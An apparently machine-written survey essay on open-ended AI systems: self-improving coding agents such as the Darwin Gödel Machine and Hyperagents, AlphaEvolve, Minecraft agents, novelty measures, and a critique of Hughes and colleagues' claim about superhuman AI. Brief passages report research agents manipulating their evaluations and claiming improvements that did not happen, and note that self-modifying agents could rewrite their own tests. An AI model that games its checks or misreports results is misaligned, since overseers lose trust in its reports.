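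*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) extends this design to groups of three agents that share what they learn. Each agent plays in its own copy of the same world and sets its own goal every in-game morning, so there is no separate task proposer. At the next dawn, its language model reviews the day and separates private memories, such as the location of a chest, from lessons that could help others. Every two days, the system merges these lessons into a shared store. It combines duplicates and resolves contradictions, for instance by noting that a lesson applies only at night. The agents also share their programs, but only the agent that wrote a program can change it.

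Yuan and colleagues compared OpenKAGE with three other methods: their own versions of Voyager and Echo, and an agent that planned but kept no lasting memory or skills. Echo makes up new tasks by analogy with past successes. All four methods used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each played for 30 game days in ten groups of three agents. The hardest milestones were obtaining obsidian, which requires a diamond pickaxe, and using it to build a portal to another dimension, the Nether.

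| Method | Deaths per agent | Reached diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, rebuilt | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Echo, rebuilt | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Planning only | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The first row measures a rebuilt version of Voyager, which differs from the original and runs on a different model. OpenKAGE's lead is clearest on the last two milestones, but the numbers are small. The six agents that obtained obsidian came from four of the ten groups, and they are not independent trials because agents in the same group share knowledge.

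Sharing seems useful. When an agent used a stored skill, another agent had written it 62 to 65 percent of the time. Without sharing, only two agents obtained obsidian and one entered the Nether. When lessons were shared but not merged, no agent reached either milestone. Removing the private memories reduced deaths from 16.2 to 11.6 per agent, but no agent then obtained obsidian. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per version are too few to determine which component the results depend on.

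They also gave the accumulated knowledge to new agents that used a weaker model. Seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it. The knowledge can therefore remain useful after both the agents and the model that produced it are replaced.

Yuan and colleagues use "open-ended" to mean that there is no predefined endpoint, and they don't measure novelty. Minecraft's designers created the steps that lead to the Nether, and the language models were almost certainly trained on text about them. The agents have not taken these steps in play before, but their progress would not surprise anyone who knows the game.

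### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also train on problems it sets itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes tasks and solves them, and it learns from both. An environment, such as a program that runs code, turns each proposal into a problem with an answer it can check, so the method needs no problems written by people. The reward for proposing a task depends on how much the model is likely to improve by solving it. In a simple version, the reward would be the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. With eight attempts, two successes would give a reward of 0.75, seven would give 0.125, and eight would give zero. This applies the principle behind POET's limits on difficulty to problems written as text or code. Such a reward keeps the problems hard enough to be useful, but it does nothing to make them interesting.

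### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) evolve programs using a language model instead of random mutation. The model writes the changes, and the evolutionary part of the system tests which ones work.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. The system then prompts a language model with programs from its database, and the model writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and the best correct ones go into the database for the next round. To stop the database from filling with near-copies of the current best program, AlphaEvolve can keep several separate populations or use MAP-Elites, with program length as one of the features.

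If the aim is to pack as many circles as possible into a square, a person writes an evaluator that checks whether any circles overlap and counts how many there are. A program might place the circles in rows. A language model might then change the program to shift every other row sideways, and the evaluator would show whether more circles fit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how researchers applied this process to many mathematical problems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, also lists uses in data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication.

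The method does not seem to depend on one company's models. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models whose weights anyone can download. The comparison uses those published results rather than runs with equal computing budgets.

AlphaEvolve's programs can surprise experts, but the system works towards a fixed objective and can't decide that another problem would be more interesting. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied mathematical experts using AlphaEvolve, found that to set the objective, they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. They also discovered requirements they hadn't thought to state when they saw the system's output. The experts therefore did the open-ended part of the research, deciding what to look for.

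### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve uses a fixed system to modify programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves the program that makes the modifications. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

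The DGM starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work and gives it tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The DGM then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent has some chance.
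2. **Find a weakness.** The parent's language model reads the records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents take a longer test.
5. **Store it.** The new agent goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

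Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40 percent of tasks and has seven offspring gets a weight of $0.40/8=0.05$. One that solves 20 percent and has one offspring gets $0.20/2=0.10$, so the DGM is twice as likely to choose the second agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figures are more reliable because the DGM picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, which favours agents that were lucky on those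 tasks.

Most of the improvements were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could work on a few lines. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. These changes helped with other models too. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The newer model did no better than the old one in the original agent, so the simple starting code was probably limiting both. The evolved agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent with results verified by the benchmark's team, but not as well as the best commercial agents.

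Zhang and colleagues also removed each main component in turn. When the original agent made all the modifications, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that better coding agents also make better changes to agents. When the system had no archive and always modified its latest version, it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The archive result fits the stepping-stone argument. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. But always modifying the latest version is a weak baseline, because one bad change can damage every later version. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the archive's benefit came from keeping unpromising agents and how much came from being able to return to a good one.

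### Improving the improver

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build on the DGM. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents. An agent with a high score may have poor offspring, so the system estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this quantity clade-level metaproductivity. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it. Group-Evolving Agents lets agents learn from one another's records instead of only from their own.

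The DGM relies on the fact that modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Learning to write better poetry would give an agent no such advantage. The DGM also could not change the step that turns test records into a proposed feature, which people had written. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor and the work of some of the same researchers, puts the code that performs the task and the code that makes the modifications into one program, and the agent can edit all of it.

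They tested hyperagents on two unfamiliar kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks the agents had not seen. The highest possible score for predicting decisions is 1.

| System | Predicting decisions on papers | Designing robot rewards |
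|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with a fixed modifier | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros in the middle column are misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would get half of the decisions right, so much of the gap between 0.0 and 0.710 comes from learning how to submit an answer. The adapted DGM is a more useful comparison. Hyperagents did slightly better than it on both tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and nobody had to adapt them by hand. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, which is close to the DGM's result.

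Some hyperagents wrote themselves code to track scores and keep notes. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that the latest version accepted 94 percent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next version set stricter acceptance rules.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this ability to improve carries over to another subject, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They took the modifying code from earlier runs and kept it fixed. In 50 rounds, it raised a new task agent's score from 0.0 to 0.620, while the original modifying code typically produced no improvement. But given 200 rounds and the freedom to edit everything, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for those that started with the earlier code. This difference was not significant either. The earlier experience gave hyperagents a faster start, but the experiment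 doesn't show that it let them get further. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024, extends automation to whole research papers. Language models propose ideas in machine learning, write and run the experiments, and write up the results. The second version, from 2025, explores different experiments as branches of a tree. The paper's title describes the discovery as "workshop-level", which refers to the workshops that accompany academic conferences. Papers usually get into these workshops more easily than into the conferences.

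Judging a paper is harder than scoring a program. The AI Scientist has an automated reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues compared with hyperagents. It predicted 63 percent of the conferences' decisions correctly. That is not far above chance, although no system could be expected to get close to 100 percent, because human reviewers often disagree too. A search that relied on this reviewer would often keep weak papers and discard good ones.

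### What people still supply

All of these systems leave something open that earlier ones fixed, but none leaves everything open.

| System | What the system can change | What judges success | Weights of the language model | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Which tasks the agent practises | Tests in code, some by GPT-4 | Fixed | Two games and a kitchen |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, worlds and rewards | Code by a language model | Fixed | One robot in one simulator |
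| Voyager and OpenKAGE | Goals, skills and stored knowledge | The game and a language model | Fixed | Minecraft |
| Absolute Zero | Problems and the model itself | An environment that checks answers | Trained | Problems the environment can check |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Programs | An evaluator that people supply | Fixed | One problem that people choose |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding benchmarks | Fixed | Programming |
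| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that modifies it | Benchmarks | Fixed | Four kinds of task that people chose |
| AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and papers | Experiments and an automated reviewer | Fixed | Machine learning |

In most of these systems, the language model's weights stay the same. Hughes and colleagues say that context and an outside check might let such a model recombine ideas in an open-ended way, and the archive and the evaluator roughly supply these. The model still limits which changes the system is likely to find, as Zhang and colleagues say of the DGM. They suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, which would take far more computing power.

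Evaluation is harder to make open-ended. OMNI-EPIC writes its own tests, and people disagreed with more than a quarter of the results. The DGM and hyperagents use benchmarks that people wrote, which are more reliable but cover only what those people thought to test. An agent that could rewrite its own tests could raise its score without becoming more capable. Zhang and colleagues ran preliminary experiments in which hyperagents could change how the search chooses parents, but did not let them change the evaluation, partly for safety.

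## Do present systems keep producing novelty, or do they level off?

To find out whether a system keeps producing new things, researchers have to run it for a long time and count or rate its artifacts. Rising benchmark scores, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, do not show this. In such runs, novelty usually levels off. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems eventually stop becoming more complex. The newest experiments replace evolving programs or human users with language models, and these also produced a great deal of repetition. The measures are poor, however. Most of them can count trivial variation as novelty, and some can miss unexpected kinds of novelty.

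### Counting what survives

In 1998, Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed classifying evolving systems by how many new species appear and do well. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, describes the three statistics they used:

- **Diversity** is the number of species at a given time.
- **Cumulative activity** adds up how well each species has done over its lifetime, then averages over all species.
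- **New activity** is the number of species whose activity has passed a threshold, divided by the diversity.

A species can also become common by luck. To correct for this, a researcher runs a neutral shadow model, a copy of the simulation without natural selection. Standish did this with Ecolab, his simulated ecology, where a species gains activity only when its population exceeds its shadow's. If the shadow stays at 90 while the species numbers 80, 100 and 120 at three successive counts, the species' activity is $0+10+30=40$. Standish set his threshold at 50 because luck could easily explain anything lower.

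Bedau's highest class requires diversity that grows without limit and new species that keep passing the threshold. The artificial-life models Tierra and Echo did not reach it, but the fossil record from the Cambrian onwards did. However, Standish estimates that splitting one continent into six isolated ones of equal size would by itself multiply diversity by $6^{0.7}$, or about 3.5, so some of the growth in diversity seen in the fossil record may be due to geography.

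*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls this classification the best test available, although few researchers use it. It also points out that the statistics can't distinguish novelties that build on earlier ones from those that don't. A species can also gain activity merely by staying common. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies patterns that move and compete in a simulated world, therefore adds a version of the activity measure that gives credit only while a component's share of the population is growing.

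A harder problem is that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they have specified in advance, as Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*. A program that counts single-celled species would not register the first many-celled animal as new. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues more generally that any measure based on a model of an open-ended system's current behaviour will eventually fail to capture what the system does. Measures can just as easily overcount novelty. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple system, built by Hintze, that produces different entities forever, all of them statistically much the same.

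### Challenges, predictions and judges

Enhanced POET counts only solved terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard, which excludes most junk. But the count could keep rising even if each new terrain only had a slightly wider gap than the last. The measure works only for systems that produce both tasks and agents, so it doesn't apply to pictures or research papers.

The Hughes definition suggests a more general measure: training a model on a system's past artifacts and tracking how badly it predicts later ones. Packard and colleagues describe a similar study of patents, in which a learning algorithm processed the stream of patents as it grew. A new cluster of technologies counted as interesting if it was statistically significant enough for the algorithm to detect. This test is definite, but it measures whether the algorithm detected a pattern, not how badly it had predicted it. Prediction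 error also has a weakness, since a model that learns badly would make almost any system look novel.

Language models can judge novelty when nobody knows what kind of artifact to expect. They can read thousands of artifacts and compare each with all the earlier ones. But the judge may share the biases of the models that made the artifacts, and its novelty ratings may not match a person's.

*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely connected in a simulated lineage, so growth in one doesn't establish growth in the others.

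### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of human visitors. The agents were copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. They bred pictures from the same kind of small neural network as the human visitors did, so the results can be compared directly. In each session, an agent started from an archived picture or a random set, chose parents through 20 generations of 15 pictures, and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, with ten agents working in parallel on a shared archive. The researchers repeated each setting six times.

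The experiment varied how many earlier steps of a session the agents could see, how many simulated personalities they had, and how often a random choice replaced their own. A language model wrote up to 1,000 personalities.

To measure spread, Earle and colleagues used a neural network to place every picture in a space where similar pictures lie close together. They picked 100 pictures as far apart as possible, then measured how far the others were from the nearest of these. They did the same with captions written by Gemini. They also counted how many of 1,824 common objects the archive depicted recognisably. Higher scores are better in every column.

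| Setting | Resemblance to common objects | Spread of pictures | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (one earlier step, no personalities) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| No earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Whole session, with a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
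| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the default setting, the agents' pictures were hardly more varied than those from random choices. The archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone. Seeing one earlier step helped agents notice that they were repeating themselves, but seeing ten made the repetition worse. Several of the ten-step runs filled up with nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that agents with a longer record of their own choices kept reinforcing those choices.

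Using ten personalities did not help either. Each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive, and one looking for the colour of terracotta published a long series of plain reddish swatches. With 1,000 personalities, the captions became slightly more varied than those for the human archive. However, 10 to 20 percent of the pictures in these archives were noisy grey patterns that meant nothing to the researchers. Earle and colleagues think the patterns worked like adversarial images, which cause neural networks to detect things that aren't there, so the best score in the table is partly due to a failure of the measure.

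The scores measure only the finished archives, so they don't show whether variety was still growing at the end. Adding an exact copy of a picture leaves the spread unchanged, so the scores don't penalise repetition either. The table probably overstates how varied the archives were. Earle and colleagues think most of the settings should be run for longer.

### A society that writes notes

In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can leave notes that outlast them. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 time steps, and can talk, reproduce, and share or steal energy. They run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small language model whose weights stay fixed, so the population can accumulate knowledge only outside the model, mainly in the notes. The experiment compared eight versions of the world, running each five times for up to 3,000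 steps. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the novelty of every note from 0 to 5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 traced which earlier notes had influenced it.

The table gives averages for four versions. Notes count as highly novel if they scored above 4.2.

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Complexity of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, readable notes) | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
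| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents unable to read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents told to be creative wrote many notes but neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations soon died out. In the standard version, notes built on one another. In one run, agents introduced themselves, proposed joint projects, agreed on rules for sharing energy, and then combined those rules with maps of food in a master plan. The longest chain of influence in a standard run averaged 175 notes, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Some subjects appeared late. Around step 2,600 of one run, agents posted orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom.

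Novelty did not accumulate in the same way. Most notes in every version scored zero, and only 0.4 percent of those in the standard version scored above 3. *TerraLingua* still concludes that the standard version supports open-ended cultural evolution, because its rare novelties came with long chains and fairly complex notes.

The evidence is mixed. The chains show that agents reused earlier work, but many of the 175 notes may be small edits to the same plan, and a population that lives longer has more time to build a long chain. The complexity scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether notes kept getting more complex. The judge also gave the maximum novelty score, 5, to a note beginning "Hello, I'm alive!" at the very start of a run, so no later note in that run could score higher.

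### How research agents handle evidence

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent's claims follow from its experiments, not whether the agent keeps producing novelty, despite the benchmark's name. A language model extracts the agent's statements and actions from the record of its work, and code checks every quotation against the record. A statement earns credit only if the agent did something that tested it.

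Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 of these, an agent had ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model. The table gives average scores for those 91 runs, from 0 to 1. "Evidence" measures whether the agent's beliefs rest on results, "experiments" whether it read its results and learned something from them, and "revision" how often it repaired or explained a failed idea. The last column is 1 for an agent that never manipulated the evaluation.

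| Model | Evidence | Experiments | Revision | No manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | no score | 0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 (one run) | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Low scores for experiments do not necessarily mean poor research, because a model scores badly there if its record leaves out its reasoning. Comparing claims with logged results is more informative. In a contest to train a language model quickly, only 16 percent of the improvements agents claimed were real, and on chip design tasks 29 percent were. In the training contest, 60 percent of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that had not happened. An open-ended search with the same error rate would fill its archive with false improvements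 and base later work on them.

The records also suggest that agents lose out when they stop looking for new ideas, though better agents may simply have more of them. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. On the chip tasks, the fourth and later attempts at an idea took up 36 percent of the experiments but produced only 10 percent of the real gain. The median chip run stopped after 19 percent of its allotted time, so the agents could have continued.

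### Is repetition built into language models?

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) tested an agent that had to set its own goals over a long period. It kept generating the same tasks and could not tell what was worth remembering. The paper attributes both failures to training, which teaches language models to solve one well-defined problem at a time. It proposes training them to explore instead.

Some evidence suggests that such training works. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to explore software through its graphical interface. The agent learned from whether its actions ran code it had not reached before, while also learning what to keep in memory. It explored more than other models with public weights and about as deeply as a proprietary one. Training can therefore change repetition at least partly. But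 a program contains a finite amount of code, so this signal eventually runs out.

Results from machine learning competitions also suggest that language models can do more than repeat what people have done. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) reports that agents explored approaches unlike those of human competitors. The unusual approaches were no more successful, and only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs would have earned a medal.

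The paper also reports that when agents refined approaches that were very novel but had little impact, novelty fell in 53.8 percent of cases and the median change in impact was zero. This is weak evidence of convergence, because 53.8 percent is barely more than half and approaches chosen for being unusually novel are likely to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

### How close they come to the definition

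None of these experiments shows a system meeting the Hughes definition, even over the length of a run. They didn't test learnability, which would require measuring whether an observer who had seen more artifacts predicted later ones better. Long chains of notes suggest that earlier notes would help an observer predict later ones, but they would also help if the system only repeated itself.

The evidence on novelty is a little better. Enhanced POET kept producing terrains that were new challenges for its own walkers throughout its 60,000 rounds. In runs of at most 3,000 steps, TerraLingua occasionally produced artifacts that a Claude judge rated as novel. The formal definition requires only that a harder-to-predict artifact always appears later, so TerraLingua's many repetitive notes don't count against it. There is evidence that the agents' version of Picbreeder had produced variety after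 2,000 sessions, but not that the variety kept growing.

Systems level off for different reasons. Researchers attributed the levelling off in the original POET and in AdA to a limited supply of tasks, and in AdA also to the size of the agent's network. In Geb, the artificial-life system that passed a test for unbounded evolution, Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of the most complex individuals grows only with the logarithm of the world's size or of the permitted number of neurons, whichever is smaller, so each further gain of the same size requires doubling both.

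In Ecolab, diversity stops growing because of how the model creates new species. More species can coexist only if each interacts with a smaller share of the others. But new species inherit their parents' connections, and random changes are as likely to add connections as to remove them, so that share stays about the same. When Standish wiped out random species to simulate a mass extinction, diversity only returned to about its earlier level.

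In Picbreeder, people found more variety than the agents did with the same kind of network, so a shortage of possible pictures can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is how the agents selected pictures. They kept returning to the same few as starting points, even when random choices had made the archive more varied. The results also depended on the model, and a newer one was not always better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it kept refining particular images, and two smaller Qwen models produced only noise.

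TerraLingua's comparisons show that readable notes matter for building on earlier work, because chains stayed short without them. The comparisons don't explain why most notes were repetitive. All eight versions used the same language model, so it is unclear whether a stronger one would have written more original notes.

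## Is open-endedness essential for superhuman AI?

Hughes and colleagues claim that every superhuman AI must be open-ended, although no AI system has yet been shown to stay open-ended even for the length of one run. They also claim that training on a fixed collection of human data will not produce superhuman AI, because discovery takes experience. Either claim could be true without the other. A superhuman AI might have to be open-ended but still come from fixed data, or it might need experience without producing endless novelty.

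### The argument in steps

Hughes and colleagues make the case for open-endedness in two sentences. Open-ended invention is how people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology, so an AI that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks must have the property too. The steps below fill this in with what they write elsewhere about novelty and usefulness:

1. A superhuman AI does a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
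2. These tasks include discovering new knowledge.
3. Discoveries that no human could have made are novel to people.
4. People can use such discoveries only if they can learn from them.
5. A superhuman AI therefore produces things that are both novel and learnable to people, which makes it open-ended.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, since a machine could outperform every surgeon, pilot and translator without discovering anything. But few people would call an AI superhuman if human scientists could do research that it couldn't. Step 2 is reasonable as part of the definition of superhuman AI, but the conclusion is then partly true by definition.

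Step 3 has a larger gap, because an AI could outdo people without producing novelty forever, as the formal definition requires. Suppose an AI found a cure for every known disease, solved every open problem mathematicians had written down, and then produced nothing new. No human could match that record, yet the AI would fail the novelty condition. The claim would be easier to defend with a time horizon, for example that a superhuman AI must stay open-ended for as long as it is ahead of human science, but Hughes and colleagues do not give one.

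As for step 4, people often use things they don't understand. Bayer sold aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered how it works. An AI could supply a series of drugs that work for reasons no chemist could follow. If studying the earlier drugs didn't help anyone predict the later ones, the series would be useful and novel but not learnable.

### The observer changes partway through

Hughes and colleagues deny that present foundation models are open-ended because an observer who had modelled one completely would find nothing new in its output. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI that stopped learning after training would still outperform every human but would not be open-ended.

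A defender can reply that people would keep finding such an AI novel because no human could model it. That is probably right, but no human can model a large language model's training data either. The table compares the two systems using the same two observers for each.

| Observer | Foundation model trained on fixed data | Superhuman AI that no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A person | May seem open-ended for a long time | May seem open-ended until the person can no longer follow it |
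| Someone who can model the system completely | Not open-ended | Not open-ended |

The argument works only if the foundation model fails and the superhuman AI passes, and neither row gives that result. Hughes and colleagues get it by switching rows, first introducing their examples as judgements from a human point of view, then judging foundation models from the point of view of "any observer who can model their training dataset".

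In a separate argument about human observers, they argue that foundation models do badly at finding solutions that are both new and correct, even in narrower tasks such as planning. This was a fair criticism of 2024 models. But it concerns a lack of ability that later models might not share, and in mathematics it is now out of date.

Another possible reply is that an AI that can't learn would not count as superhuman. However, an AI can learn without changing its weights if it runs experiments, stores the results and reads them later, as Voyager did with its library of skills. A superhuman AI that learns this way might well be open-ended, but its weights could have come from ordinary training.

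### Any superhuman AI, or only a desirable one?

Learnability is a more serious problem for the claim, because Hughes and colleagues themselves describe how a superhuman system can lose it. A more general system may produce things too complex for people to oversee, much as AlphaZero became too strange for average Go players to learn from. They write that such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". It would still be just as capable, so a superhuman AI can fail to meet their definition of open-endedness.

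One way to defend the claim that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI is to choose a different observer, such as another AI or the system itself. The claim could then hold for many more superhuman systems, but it would no longer imply that people learn anything from them.

The other is to read it as a claim about the superhuman AI that people should want. Several passages in the paper support this reading. Hughes and colleagues say that for superhuman AI to be useful and safe, its discoveries should be understandable and beneficial to humanity, and they treat keeping human observers informed as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. Read this way, the claim is plausible, but then nobody can assume that a superhuman AI will be open-ended for people, because its builders would have to make it so.

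### From the property to a training method

Even if every superhuman AI had to be open-ended, its builders might not need to use open-ended methods. AlphaGo, for example, was trained to win at one game, yet it produced results that were open-ended by the Hughes definition.

The claim about fixed data concerns training, and it is more modest than the paper's title suggests. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that any superhuman AI will have trained on some body of data, which someone could in principle have collected beforehand. They argue only that nobody is likely to do this efficiently. To keep surprising and teaching an observer, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. A system could learn to do this from a fixed dataset only if the data recorded how ideas develop, and such records are rare. A published proof, for example, usually leaves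 out failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues also cite a forecast that high-quality text for training may soon run out.

They propose instead a system modelled on science, which forms hypotheses, tests them against a source of evidence and adds the results to its own training data. They call this the fastest path to superhuman AI. That may be true, but it doesn't show that open-endedness is essential, since there may be slower paths without it.

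Jeff Clune made a related case in his 2019 paper *AI-GAs*. He argued that most researchers try to discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope to assemble them later. He proposed instead AI-generating algorithms, which would search for neural network designs, learning algorithms, and learning environments. His evidence was that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and that Darwinian evolution, starting from simple organisms, produced human intelligence.

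Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it doesn't show that the process is necessary. The most capable general models since 2019 have used neural networks that people designed and have started from enormous amounts of human text, which looks much more like the approach Clune criticised. By 2022 he was also recommending human data, and Hughes and colleagues quote his line about "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets". They also point out that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended. If its goal were to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a human in conversation, it could stop producing anything new once it had passed.

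*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is closer to the claim about fixed data. In it, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI trained on human data cannot get far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions instead of human opinion. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

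If Silver and Sutton are right, their argument supports the view that fixed data are not enough, but not that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because an agent can learn from experience for years in pursuit of a single reward. For example, a program that trades shares might learn from experience every day with profit as its only reward.

Published responses have discussed the definition of open-endedness and the methods for achieving it more than the claim that it is necessary. Momennejad and Raileanu mention the claim in passing, then object to the emphasis on stepping stones because an agent can store a whole skill without learning its parts. They propose training a model to predict the next basic operation in a line of reasoning, such as a comparison or the retrieval of a fact, so that it learns a small set of reusable operations. Self-play and automatic curricula could then extend the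 set. This approach would pursue open-ended ability with a fixed objective at the centre of training, but it does not refute the claim of necessity.

### The plateau that was supposed to come

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues made one testable prediction, that progress from scaling up models trained on passive data "will soon plateau". Passive data, such as text from the web, are collected in advance, and the model has no part in producing them.

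AI as a whole did not plateau, as its progress in mathematics shows. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the keeper of a website about the problems had missed. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten more results that August. By September, OpenAI was claiming to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also said that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI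 shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

This does not refute the forecast, which was only about scaling on passive data. Since late 2024, the leading laboratories have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests.

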